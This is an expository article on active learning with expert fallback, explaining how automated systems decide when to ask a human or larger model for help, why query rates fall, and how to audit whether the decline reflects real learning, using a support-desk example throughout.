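# Active learning with expert fallback: how often systems ask for help, and how to audit the trend

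## Systems that learn from the expert they fall back on

In active learning with expert fallback, an automated system receives cases one after another. It decides most of them itself, passes the ones it is unsure about to an expert, and learns from the expert's answers. The expert is usually a person but can be a larger, more expensive model. Companies use these systems for tasks such as answering customers' questions and screening account holders against watchlists.

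The makers of these systems often promise that the system will need the expert less and less as it gains experience. Mathematicians can prove this under some conditions. But requests for help can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to learning, so the promise needs checking case by case.

### The loop at a support desk

Take a company's support desk. Customers write in, software built on a language model answers what it can, and the staff answer the rest. A question that ends up with the staff goes through five steps:

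1. The question arrives: "Can I still return a lamp I bought five weeks ago?"
2. The software drafts an answer, and a *query rule*, the procedure that decides case by case whether to ask, holds the draft back, perhaps because the software's confidence is low.
3. The question goes to a member of staff. This request is a *query*. The staff member's reply goes to the customer and settles the case.
4. The software stores the question together with the reply.
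5. The system is now different: it can look the reply up, or its makers retrain it on the reply, so that the next question about a late return may not need the staff.

If the query rule lets the draft through at step 2, the customer gets it and the loop ends. Nobody supplies the right answer, so the system stores nothing new.

Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study almost exactly this desk in mathematical form. Each question becomes a point in space, placed so that similar questions lie close together, and each stock answer has its own region of that space, which the system has to discover. In their experiments a correct guess scores 1, a call to the expert scores −1 and a wrong guess scores −10. For the present question alone, guessing has a higher expected score than calling only if the guess has more than a 9/11 chance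 of being right, or about 82%. But the expert's answer may also help with later questions, so it can be worth asking even when the guess looks slightly better.

Commercial systems vary considerably in how they carry out the last step. Liu, He and Zhang (2026), in *Help Without Being Asked*, describe Vigil, an assistant on ByteDance's cloud platform. They note that ordinary support agents leave the conversation when a human takes over, so they learn nothing from the cases they failed on. Vigil stays in the conversation, extracts the human analyst's solution and saves it as a question-and-answer pair for later use, without retraining.

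Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, retrain their model on operators' corrections. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary log records raised accuracy from about 15% to 26% on test cases where operators had overruled the software, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%.

If a system learns only by retraining, learning cannot reduce its requests for help between one retraining and the next, so any decline in that period must have another cause. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fed the judgements of Airbnb's support agents directly into model updates and cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks.

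### Active learning, learning to defer, and the combination

Two older lines of research each cover half of this loop.

In classical active learning, the learner requests labels (right answers) only to train. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) distinguishes a pool-based form, where the learner picks from a fixed collection of unlabelled examples, from a stream-based form, where examples arrive one at a time and the learner must decide on the spot whether to request a label. The support desk would be doing pool-based active learning if it took 50,000 old questions, which customers had long since had replies to, and let the software choose 500 for the staff to label. The aim is an accurate model at the end of training, and mistakes made along the way usually do no harm. The learner stops asking when the labelling budget runs out.

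In learning to defer, the expert is a fallback. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term for a model that can either predict or output PASS, which leaves the decision to an outside decision-maker. The model should take into account how good that decision-maker is. In the paper's example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is worse, so the model should predict even when it is uncertain. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier to predict and a rejector to decide when to defer.

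The training normally happens in advance. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the learner starts with a fixed pool of experts and a data set that contains the right answer and each expert's answer for every example. A support desk that installed such a policy and left it alone would have no reason to expect fewer requests for help next year, because the software would hand over the same sorts of question at the same rate.

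In these systems, a single request to an expert both resolves the case and provides a training label. *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions* (Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh, 2021) calls this "dual purpose" labelling and illustrates it with a video-hosting site. When a human reviewer looks at a video, the verdict becomes training data, and the software no longer needs to judge that video. The choice of which videos to send to reviewers therefore determines both which examples the model learns from and which it has to handle alone.

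### Feedback only from the cases it asks about

These two sets of examples do not overlap, which is the main difficulty with this arrangement. The system learns the right answer only when it asks the expert. Researchers call this one-sided or selective feedback.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the classic example, which goes back to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992. In a packing plant, a learner sees apples one by one and has to tell the good from the rotten by appearance. It learns the truth about an apple only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines the problem formally as one with two possible predictions, where the true label is revealed after only one of them. The support desk differs slightly, since asking the staff is an extra option alongside all the possible answers, but there too the system learns nothing from a question unless it asks.

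Dang and colleagues instead assume that the system gets feedback after each of its own predictions on whether it was right, but not on what the right answer was. A support desk would come close to this if every customer reliably reported bad answers. Some customers do complain, but one who is wrongly told that the return period is over may keep the item and never report the error.

One-sided feedback makes it hard for a system to know how well it does on its own. Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the rule for asking is fixed and the aim is to find the model that does best on the cases the system handles without asking. The rule only provides answers for cases where the system asks, and these carry no information about how well a model does on the rest. Their algorithm therefore has to request some additional labels outside the rule.

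It can also trap a system in a mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) simulates a language model that answers each question twenty times and uses the amount of agreement as its confidence level. The system has to learn from expert reviews how often the model is right at each level. One version of the system relies only on the average so far. If the first few reviewed answers at some level happen to be right, this version stops sending questions from that level to the expert. It then gets no more reviews at that level, so it never corrects its overestimate.

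Saketos and colleagues ran this version 100 times in each of nine settings and compared the share of questions it sent to the expert with its *regret*, the extra loss it accumulated relative to a policy that knew the true accuracies. The correlation was between −0.85 and −0.95, so runs that sent fewer questions to the expert tended to have higher regret. In one setting, the share sent to the expert varied from 15% to 31% between runs, and the regret from 11 to 10,658. Anyone who ranked these runs by how rarely they used the expert would have placed some of the worst at the top. A more cautious version, which used a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until it had enough evidence, did not show this pattern.

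### Terms for describing the record

Suppose the support desk receives 1,000 questions in March and the software passes 200 of them to the staff. The *query rate* is the share of cases in a period that the system asks the expert about, so March's rate is 20%. *Total queries* is the running count since the desk opened, so March adds 200.

The other 800 questions are *kept cases*, which the system decides itself. Wrong decisions on kept cases are *silent errors*, which no expert sees unless someone checks. If 40 of the 800 customers got a wrong answer, the silent error rate is 5%. If the software keeps 900 questions in April and still gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 45 silent errors, so it misleads more customers although it is no worse. High confidence does not rule out silent errors. On a set of medical questions, Saketos and colleagues found that when all twenty answers from the model Qwen3-4B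 agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time.

The *case mix* is the share of each kind of case in the stream of questions, for instance 60% about passwords, 30% about bills and 10% about refunds. In a *stationary stream*, every case is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. The desk's stream is roughly stationary if its products and customers stay the same and one question doesn't help predict the next. It is not stationary when an outage makes a hundred people write in about the same fault within an hour.

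Much of the theory assumes stationarity. Réveillard and colleagues call this assumption essential to their results, because an opponent who chose every question near the border between two answers could force the system either to call the expert nearly every time or to constantly risk error.

Some statistical methods don't need independent data, only exchangeable data. A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it is equally probable. For example, suppose a coin toss assigns a new desk to either business customers or households, and questions are then drawn independently from that group. If the software isn't given the group, the questions are not independent relative to the information it has, because the first one gives a clue to the rest. They are still exchangeable, because their order carries no information.

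*Concept drift* is a change over time in the right answer to the same case. If the company shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, the stored reply to the question about the five-week-old lamp becomes wrong. Cacciarelli and Kulahci use "drifting" more broadly, for any change in the statistical properties of a stream, which would include a change in the mix of cases. The narrower sense is more useful for a support desk, because a new refund policy makes stored replies wrong and a rush of refund questions does not.

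### A rate that tends to zero and a total that keeps growing

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turn the hope that a system will become self-sufficient into a condition on its total queries. The system has *sublinear queries* if the total grows more slowly than the number of cases. If Q(T) is the number of queries in the first T cases, this means the query rate, Q(T)/T, tends to zero as T grows.

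It does not mean that the requests stop. Suppose the support desk's total grows with the square root of the number of questions:

| Questions so far | Queries so far | Query rate over the whole record | Queries among the latest 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 5 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 0.5 |

The staff receive another 900 requests between the ten-thousandth question and the millionth, so some staff will always be needed. The desk still saves them work, because a desk that kept asking about 1% of questions would have sent them 10,000 requests by the millionth.

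The staff's workload also depends on traffic. If the query rate falls from 20% to 10% while the number of questions per day rises from 1,000 to 3,000, daily requests to staff rise from 200 to 300. A log of a million questions cannot by itself establish that the query rate "tends to zero", because that claim is about an endless stream and the rate could level off above zero after the log ends.

### The claim and the three things needed to judge it

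The claim to examine is that requests fall *because the system has learned*. Learning should lower the query rate, but several other things also lower it.

The simplest reason a system may stop asking for help is that it has reached a limit on queries. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li et al., 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that TikTok Pay uses to judge whether a user is the same person as someone on a watchlist. ARIA asks a compliance expert when its confidence is moderate or low, unless it has used up its query budget. In a test on 11,846 real cases, of which 156 were true matches, ARIA missed 31 matches with a budget of 50 queries. With no limit, it missed 9 and made 3,121 queries, about 26 for every 100 cases. Once ARIA has used its 50 queries, its query rate is zero for the remaining cases, regardless of what it has learned.

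Raising the penalty for consulting the expert has a similar effect. In one simulation by Saketos and colleagues, a wrong answer carried a penalty of 2, and the penalty for an expert review varied. Increasing the review penalty from 0 to 1 reduced the share of questions sent to the expert from 49% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 80%. At a review penalty of 3, the system sent no questions to the expert, and accuracy was 68%.

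The cases may also have become easier. Suppose the support software asks for help with 5% of password questions and 50% of refund questions. In a month with 60% password questions and 40% refund questions, its query rate is 23%. If the mix shifts to 90% and 10%, the rate drops to 9.5% without any change in the software.

Judging the claim therefore requires at least the query rate, the silent error rate and the case mix for each period. Learning is a more likely explanation if the software asks less often about the *same* kinds of question and its silent error rate does not rise. If silent errors rise as requests fall, the software may only be asking less, without having become better at answering. The support desk can read its query rate from its log and can usually work out the case mix by sorting the questions into kinds. But the log doesn't contain the right answers for the kept cases,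 so the silent error rate stays unknown until somebody checks some of them.

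## Rules for deciding when to ask

The support desk's query rule determines which drafts go to the staff, and its design limits how the query rate can change. Under some rules the rate will fall almost regardless of whether the answers are right, while under others it stays at a level chosen in advance.

### Comparing the risk of error with the fee

The oldest rule weighs the risk of a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which follows up a 1957 paper, gives the optimal version of this rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer.

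The software estimates the chance that its draft is wrong and multiplies it by the cost of an error. If the result is larger than the expert's fee, it asks the expert. For example, if the fee is 1 and an error costs 10, the software should ask whenever the estimated chance of error is above 10%. A password question with a 4% chance of error has an expected error cost of 0.4, so the software answers it. A refund question with a 25% chance of error has an expected error cost of 2.5, so paying the expert 1 is cheaper.

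This assumes the staff are always right. If they get 3% of questions wrong, asking costs 1.3 on average and the threshold rises to 13%. The fee can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for that situation. If night staff cost three times as much, the desk should ask at night only when its chance of error is above 30%, so its query rate will drop every evening.

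*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on, not the exact chance of error. A 2% chance and a 9% chance lead to the same decision if both are below the threshold. An inaccurate estimate causes a wrong decision when it puts the case on the wrong side. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and requests when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

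Under a cost rule, the query rate is the share of cases whose *estimated* risk exceeds the threshold, so it depends on the system's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose a retrained model puts the risk on refund questions at 5% when it is really 20%. The desk stops asking about refunds, and the average cost of each of those answers rises from 1 to 2, but the log records only the drop in requests.

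A system that estimates its own accuracy well may still not ask for help less often over time. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that more training data does not help when the same input can have different right answers, for instance because some information is missing. A customer who writes only "it still doesn't work" may mean a lamp or a login, and a system that judges its accuracy correctly will keep passing such messages to an expert.

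Under a softer rule, the system decides at random whether to ask, with a higher chance of asking when it is less confident. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe a version that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proposed in 2004, in which the system asks with probability b/(b + m). Here m is the case's distance from the border between two answers, and b is a setting that controls how often the system asks overall. With b = 1, a case on the border always goes to the expert, a case at distance 1 goes half the time, and a case at distance 9 goes one time in ten. Even confident mistakes therefore have some chance of reaching the expert.

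### Asking while candidate models disagree

Disagreement rules decide when to ask by comparing candidate models rather than by using a confidence score. The classic one is CAL, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner and described in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2019). The system keeps a *version space*, the set of all candidate models that fit every answer the expert has given so far. If all the candidates give the same answer for a new case, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, the case lies in the *region of disagreement*, so the system asks the expert and then removes every candidate that got the case wrong.

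Suppose the support software has to learn how long after purchase the company accepts returns. It starts with 101 candidate limits, from 0 to 100 days. The true limit is 60 days, and purchases are equally likely to be any age from 1 to 100 days.

| Age of purchase | Do the candidates disagree? | Staff's answer | Limits still possible | Chance that the next case triggers a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
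| 35 days | Yes | Accept | 35–100 | 65% |
| 80 days | Yes | Refuse | 35–79 | 44% |
| 20 days | No | Not asked | 35–79 | 44% |
| 50 days | Yes | Accept | 50–79 | 29% |
| 70 days | Yes | Refuse | 50–69 | 19% |

Eliminated candidates are never restored, so the region of disagreement can only shrink. On a stationary stream, the chance of a query therefore never rises, though how fast it falls depends on the problem. The query rate can still rise if the case mix changes, for instance if many more people want to return things they bought 51 to 69 days ago.

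CAL works only if at least one candidate is free of errors and the expert's answers are too. Suppose the next purchase is 55 days old and a member of staff refuses the return by mistake. The software strikes out every limit of 55 days or more, including the right one. The remaining candidates all agree on refusing returns after 55 to 60 days, so the software refuses them without asking, including some it should accept. The chance of a query drops from 19% to 4%, which looks like an improvement even though the expert's mistake caused it.

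Later algorithms remove a candidate only if it makes clearly more errors on the queried cases than the candidate with the fewest. Huang and colleagues do this after every fixed-size batch of answers. Designers have to choose how large the gap in errors must be. A smaller gap saves queries by removing poor candidates sooner, but it increases the risk of permanently removing the best one.

A neural network has too many possible settings to list, so practical systems often use a small committee of models instead. In *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling*, Kozal and Woźniak (2023) train nine networks. If more than half of them are confident and the confident ones agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it asks, as long as its budget lasts. CAL's guarantee doesn't extend to a committee, because all nine networks can make the same mistake, and retraining can create new disagreements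 as well as settle old ones.

Kozal and Woźniak's system also adds its own confident answers to its training data. In a preliminary test on three equally common classes, a simple version of this method let the easiest class grow to about 40% of the training set, even though the system could still ask about cases it was unsure of. They added a filter to prevent this imbalance. Without a safeguard like this, models may agree more over time partly because they have trained on their own answers.

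### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A novelty rule compares each new case with the cases the expert has already answered. The system represents every case as a point, measures the distance from the new case to the nearest answered one, and sends the new case to the expert if that distance is above a set limit.

If a system asks for help only when a new case is farther than a set limit from every case it has already asked about, the total number of queries has a ceiling that can be calculated before any data arrive. Suppose each feature of a case runs from 0 to 1, the distance between two cases is their largest difference on any feature, and the limit is 0.1. Any two queried cases must then be more than 0.1 apart, so there can be at most 10 of them with one feature and at most 100 with two. The query rate must therefore eventually tend to zero, whatever order the cases arrive in. With ten features,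 though, the ceiling is 10 billion queries, which is too high to be useful to a support desk.

The ceiling holds even if the answers are useless. Under a novelty rule, a falling rate shows that new cases resemble old ones, but not that the old answers fit them. A question about returning a lamp and one about returning a custom-made lamp may be very close together but need different replies. And if the company shortens its return period, the positions of the old questions about returns don't change, so the rule doesn't trigger a new request.

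Hendrickx and colleagues note a related weakness in filters that screen cases before they reach the predicting model. Such a filter is easy to add to an existing system, but it doesn't account for the kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong. It can detect unfamiliar cases but not familiar ones that are hard to decide.

Conformal prediction can detect both unfamiliar and ambiguous cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions with two possible answers. The system tries each answer on the new case and calculates what share of the examples, including the new one, look at least as odd as the new case with that answer. It rules out the answer if this share is no more than a chosen level, such as 5%. If one answer remains, the system gives it. If neither remains, the case is too unfamiliar, and if both remain, it is ambiguous.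 A support desk would ask for help in either situation.

If the cases are exchangeable, a refined version of this method rules out the right answer exactly 5% of the time, but the silent error rate can differ. Suppose neither answer survives in 1% of cases, both survive in 50%, and exactly one survives in 49%. The cases with no surviving answer account for 1 percentage point of the error, and those with both account for none. The other 4 points fall on the 49% of cases that the system keeps, so about 8% of those are wrong.

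The same arithmetic sets a minimum for the query rate. However good the model becomes, queries and silent errors together must make up at least 5% of all cases unless somebody changes the level. The method also needs the right answers to a fair sample of past cases, which one-sided feedback doesn't supply.

### Training a second model to route cases

In learning to defer, a second model, often called a router, sends a case to the expert if the expert's answer is likely to reduce the loss by more than the penalty for asking.

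Suppose the software has a 30% chance of being wrong about an unusual customs question, and the staff have a 28% chance. An error costs 10, and the fee for asking is 1. Under a rule that assumes the staff are always right, the software would ask, because asking would cut the expected error cost by 3. The router estimates a cut of only 0.2, which is less than the fee, so the software answers. The query rate therefore depends on the router's estimate of staff accuracy as well as on the software's own accuracy.

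There is no reason to expect a router to ask for help less often over time if it stops learning after its initial training, but one that keeps learning may ask more or less often. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that buy numerical forecasts from experts and learn to correct them. One example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth the fee at first, but they may be once the system has learned to subtract the error, so here learning makes queries more frequent.

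Such a router can get stuck, much as a system with one-sided feedback can. While the corrections are still poor, a useful expert seems not worth consulting, and if the router stops consulting that expert, the corrections stop improving. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm counters this with a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain. The router has an easier task than one at a support desk would, because it receives the true outcome every time, even when it consults no expert, just as the weather can be observed without a forecast.

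The router's design also affects how easy it is to explain a change in the request rate. Some systems combine the predictor and the router in a single model, with "ask" as one of its possible outputs. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, this can improve performance because the two parts adapt to each other in training, but it also makes their effects impossible to separate. If requests fall after retraining, it is harder to tell whether the model became better at answering or just less likely to ask.

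### Spending a fixed budget

With a budget rule, the system's makers decide what share of cases the expert can handle, and the system then picks which to send. *Source code for skactiveml.stream._uncertainty_zliobaite*, from the free software library scikit-activeml, sets this share to 10% by default.

Many budget schemes adjust their confidence threshold as they run. *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2024) uses a version in which the system asks for help when its confidence is below the threshold. The threshold falls by a small percentage after each query and rises by the same percentage after each case the system doesn't ask about. Without a budget, the system would end up asking about nearly half of all cases, because the rises and falls cancel out only at that rate. A 10% budget is well below that, so the budget sets the actual rate.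 If the system improves and becomes more confident, the threshold rises too, and the system still asks about 10% of cases. A flat query rate under such a rule therefore doesn't show that the system has failed to learn.

Some schemes ask for help more often when a *drift detector*, a program that looks for signs that the cases or the right answers have changed, fires. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, quadruple the query rate at that point and later cut it to half the normal level, so that the total over 1,000 cases stays the same. With a normal rate of 10%, the system may query 40% of the next 143 cases or so (about 57 queries), then 5% of the remaining 857 (about 43). This gave better accuracy than spreading the same number of queries evenly. But anyone who looked only at those 1,000 cases would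 see the query rate fall by seven-eighths, entirely because of the schedule.

Aguiar and Cano's system has a lower query limit for quiet periods and a higher one after it detects drift. It doesn't ask less later to make up for the extra queries. With the lower limit at 10%, it asked about 17% to 20% of cases on simulated streams. Raising the upper limit from 10% to 40% did not improve accuracy, because the system was confident enough to leave much of the allowance unused.

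These schemes depend on the detector, which may itself depend on the queries. Many detectors signal drift when errors rise on the cases the system asked about. On one simulated stream, Castellani and colleagues found that such a detector worked well only when the system asked about more than 25% of cases and the answers came back reasonably quickly. Aguiar and Cano point out that after a drift, the software may be confidently wrong and so not ask about the cases that would reveal the change.

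Castellani and colleagues therefore used a detector that looks only at the incoming cases and needs no labels. It detected drift promptly in their tests, but in many of these they had created the drift by corrupting the inputs, which such a detector can pick up. Cacciarelli and Kulahci note that if the right answers change while the cases look the same, no detector can detect the change without collecting labels. This would happen at the support desk if the company changed its return period and customers went on asking the same questions.

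### Asking partway through a task

The rules so far involve one decision per case, but a language model working on a long task can also stop partway and hand the task to an expert. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a problem of *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of when to stop collecting evidence and act. In the paper, a small model does the work and a larger one is the expert.

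The system tracks a series of signals from the small model as it writes, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words. The developers use past runs with known results to work out how common each signal is in successes and in failures. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the chance of success. Suppose the estimate starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. A signal that is twice as common in failures halves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second such signal lowers the estimate to 27%. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the larger model takes over.

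Shaikh first derives a threshold by comparing only two options, handing over now or finishing the task alone. With t steps done out of T, the system should hand over if its estimate is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

where q is the chance that the larger model gets the task right, γ is the fee, L is the cost of an error and κ is the cost of each further step. At the last step only q − γ/L remains, which is the cost rule for an expert who is sometimes wrong. In Shaikh's simulation, with q = 0.9, a fee of 0.15 and an error cost of 1, that comes to 75%.

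This version asks too early because it ignores the option of waiting for one more signal. At the first of 40 steps, the threshold is about 83% and the estimate starts at 60%, so the system handed over 62% of tasks immediately and 68% in total. The full optimal-stopping rule weighs the new evidence from another step against a penalty of only 0.002. With thresholds of 2% to 8% until the final step, the system handed over 40% of tasks, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. The small model and the tasks were the same, so the whole difference in query rate came from the rule.

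Shaikh also tested a simpler version with a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks, using two models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The small model solved 62% of the tasks alone and the large one 81%. With the threshold at 50%, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved about 75%. The two models together generated slightly less text than the small model did when finishing every task alone, because the system abandoned many failing attempts early. The benefit of asking was limited because the large model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed.

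This procedure doesn't learn from the larger model's answers, so learning can't lower the query rate until the developers refit the estimates and thresholds.

The rate can also fall for a worse reason, which is that the system fails to detect when it needs help. Shaikh shows this in the simulation by making some failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

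## Why requests become rarer when the cases come from one fixed source

On a stationary stream, a system that asks only about cases it cannot work out from earlier answers should ask less and less often. For some query rules, mathematicians can calculate how quickly the query rate falls. A hundredfold increase in the number of cases can cut the rate by a factor of 100 or by less than half. The difference depends mostly on how complicated the boundaries are between cases with different answers and on how many rare kinds of case the stream contains.

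### One feature and five answers

Suppose customers ask the support desk what it costs to send a parcel back. The price depends only on the weight, and each of the five prices covers one unbroken range of weights. The software isn't given the limits of these ranges. It quotes a price only if the parcel's weight lies between two weights for which the staff have already given that price. If the staff have said "€6" for parcels of 2.1 kg and 4.8 kg, a 3 kg parcel must also cost €6. A 4.9 kg parcel might belong to the next range, so the software refers the question to the staff.

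This software never quotes a wrong price as long as the staff are right. It queries the staff only when a parcel is lighter or heavier than every earlier parcel in its band. Suppose n parcels from one band have already arrived. When the next one arrives, each of the n + 1 parcels is equally likely to be the heaviest, so the newest is the heaviest with probability 1/(n + 1). The same holds for the lightest. The chance of a query is therefore 2/(n + 1), which is 2% after 99 parcels and 0.2% after 999. Réveillard and colleagues prove this for any distribution of weights in which exact ties have probability zero, and ties would only make queries rarer.

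The count n includes the parcels that the software priced itself. Including them causes no problem because they lay inside the known range, so the staff's answers about them would not have widened it. For the same reason, the software is not harmed by getting feedback only on the parcels it refers to staff, although such one-sided feedback can keep other systems from correcting a mistake.

The first parcel in a band always triggers a query, so the expected number of queries in the first n parcels is

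1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/n = 2H(n) − 1

where H(n) is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For 2,000 parcels H(n) is about 8.18, which gives 15.4 queries. Five bands with 2,000 parcels each therefore produce about 77 queries in 10,000 cases.

| Cases so far, spread evenly over five bands | Expected queries so far | Chance that the next case triggers a query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 54 | 1.0% |
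| 10,000 | 77 | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

Every tenfold increase in cases adds about 23 queries and cuts the query rate almost tenfold.

Réveillard and colleagues give a simpler bound of 2N log(T + 1) queries for N answers and T cases, using the natural logarithm. For five answers and 10,000 cases, this is about 92, somewhat above 77, because the bound must hold however the cases divide among the bands. Their simulations with five answers and 5,000 evenly spread cases correspond to an average of about 71 queries, close to the 70 that the harmonic formula gives for five equally common bands.

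The software could reduce its queries slightly further. Once it has seen all five prices, it can assign a parcel lighter than any before to the lightest band without asking. Réveillard and colleagues describe this refinement but leave it out of their analysis. With five bands, it would remove about a fifth of the later queries.

Only one step in the derivation requires an unchanging stream: the claim that each of the n + 1 parcels is equally likely to be the heaviest. This holds if the parcels are exchangeable, even if they aren't independent. But if parcels got heavier over the year, the newest would be the heaviest more often than 1 time in n + 1, and the query rate would fall more slowly. If every parcel were heavier than the one before, the software would ask for help every time, even though the price list never changed.

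### How quickly disagreement shrinks

The parcel software works much like CAL, the rule that asks whenever the remaining candidate models disagree. Theorists use the *disagreement coefficient* to predict how often CAL will ask in other problems. *Activized Learning* (2011) informally explains this coefficient as the rate at which the region of disagreement shrinks as the candidates get closer to the truth.

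*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the current definition of the coefficient. For each r, consider the candidates that are wrong on at most a share r of cases. The share of cases on which at least two of them disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r above a chosen error level ε.

In the earlier example, the return limit is 60 days and purchases are equally likely to be any age from 1 to 100 days. The candidates that are wrong on at most 5% of cases are the limits from 55 to 65 days. They disagree about purchases 56 to 65 days old, which make up 10% of cases. The ratio of these two percentages is 10/5 = 2, and it stays at about 2 for smaller errors, so when the software halves the error of its worst surviving candidate, it also halves the share of cases it has to ask about.

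Some equally simple rules are much harder to learn. Suppose the company recalls lamps whose serial numbers fall in a certain range, and 1% of questions are about lamps in that range. A candidate that misses the true range entirely and recalls a tiny range somewhere else is wrong on just over 1% of cases. Since that tiny range could be anywhere, such candidates disagree about almost every lamp, and the coefficient is about 100. The software has to ask about every new serial number until it finds an affected lamp, which takes 100 questions on average. After that, it only has to find the two ends of the range, and queries quickly become rare.

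The coefficient determines how many answers CAL needs to reach a given accuracy. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a version that works in rounds, each of which at least halves the region of disagreement. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the number of answers per round depends on the coefficient. If the coefficient stays bounded, CAL needs only three or four more rounds to cut the error from 1% to 0.1%, while a learner that asks about randomly chosen cases needs roughly ten times as many answers.

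The coefficient is often moderate. According to *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015), it is at most √d when cases are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball and the right answer depends on which side of a flat surface through the ball's centre a case falls. With 100 features, that is at most 10. For box-shaped rules, which set a lower and an upper limit on each of k features, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) reduced the growth of the known bound on the number of answers CAL requests from k³ log² k to k log² k.

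These figures depend on how the cases are distributed, which a company may not know. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, showed that the worst possible value of the disagreement coefficient equals a simpler quantity, the *star number*. This is the largest number of cases for which some candidate's answer to any one can change while its answers to the others stay the same. For a return limit, the star number is 2, because only the answers for the oldest accepted purchase and the youngest refused one can change on their own. For recall ranges it is infinite, because a narrow enough range can pick out any single lamp.

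*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that if the star number s is finite, the query rate under CAL after m cases is at most a constant times s/m, whatever the fixed distribution. Total queries over a stream of T cases therefore grow no faster than s times log T, apart from constants.

The constants in these bounds are large, however. For a return limit, Hanneke's theorem guarantees an average query rate of at most 76/m after m cases, while the actual rate is about 2/m. After 1,000 cases, the bound is 7.6% and the actual rate is about 0.2%. A company can use such a bound to predict the shape of the decline, but not the rate itself.

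All of this assumes an expert who is always right. Huang and colleagues calculate the count for noisy answers, with two possible answers per case. What matters in their model is how many cases are close to a toss-up, meaning that even the best answer is right only slightly more than half the time. A parameter α describes this, with values near 0 for many such cases and 1 for none. Over T cases, their system's expected number of queries grows no faster than

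d · T^((2 − 2α)/(2 − α)) · log² T

where d measures how rich the set of candidate models is. If α is 1, the power of T disappears and only the logarithm remains. If α is 1/2, total queries grow roughly as T^(2/3), so the query rate needs a thousandfold increase in cases to fall tenfold. The system is very accurate in return: over the whole stream, however long, it makes on average less than half an error more than the best candidate would. Huang and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the slow decline comes from the near toss-ups and not from a poor algorithm.

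### Many features at once

The position of a question written in ordinary language is given by an *embedding*, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, rather than by a single number such as weight. Réveillard and colleagues extend the parcel rule to such spaces with their Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC).

For each stock answer, CHC collects the questions to which the expert has given that answer and takes their *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. If a new question falls inside one of the hulls, CHC gives the corresponding answer, and otherwise it asks the expert. To test whether a question is inside a hull, the software checks whether the new point is a weighted average of that hull's stored points, which standard optimisation methods can do quickly. It doesn't need to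 construct the hulls, which would take far too long in many dimensions.

CHC's only assumption about the answers is that each one's true region is convex with flat sides, so any point between two questions with the same answer also has that answer. Every hull then lies inside its true region, so CHC never makes a mistake and its regret comes entirely from queries.

The hulls fill their regions more slowly as the number of dimensions, d, grows. After n random points, the share of a region still outside the hull is roughly proportional to log^(d−1)(n)/n, a result Bárány and Buchta published in 1993. For a square with evenly spread points, the share is about (8/3) log(n)/n. After 1,000 points, about 1.8% of the square is still outside the hull, compared with 0.2% of a line segment, mainly because few points land near the square's corners.

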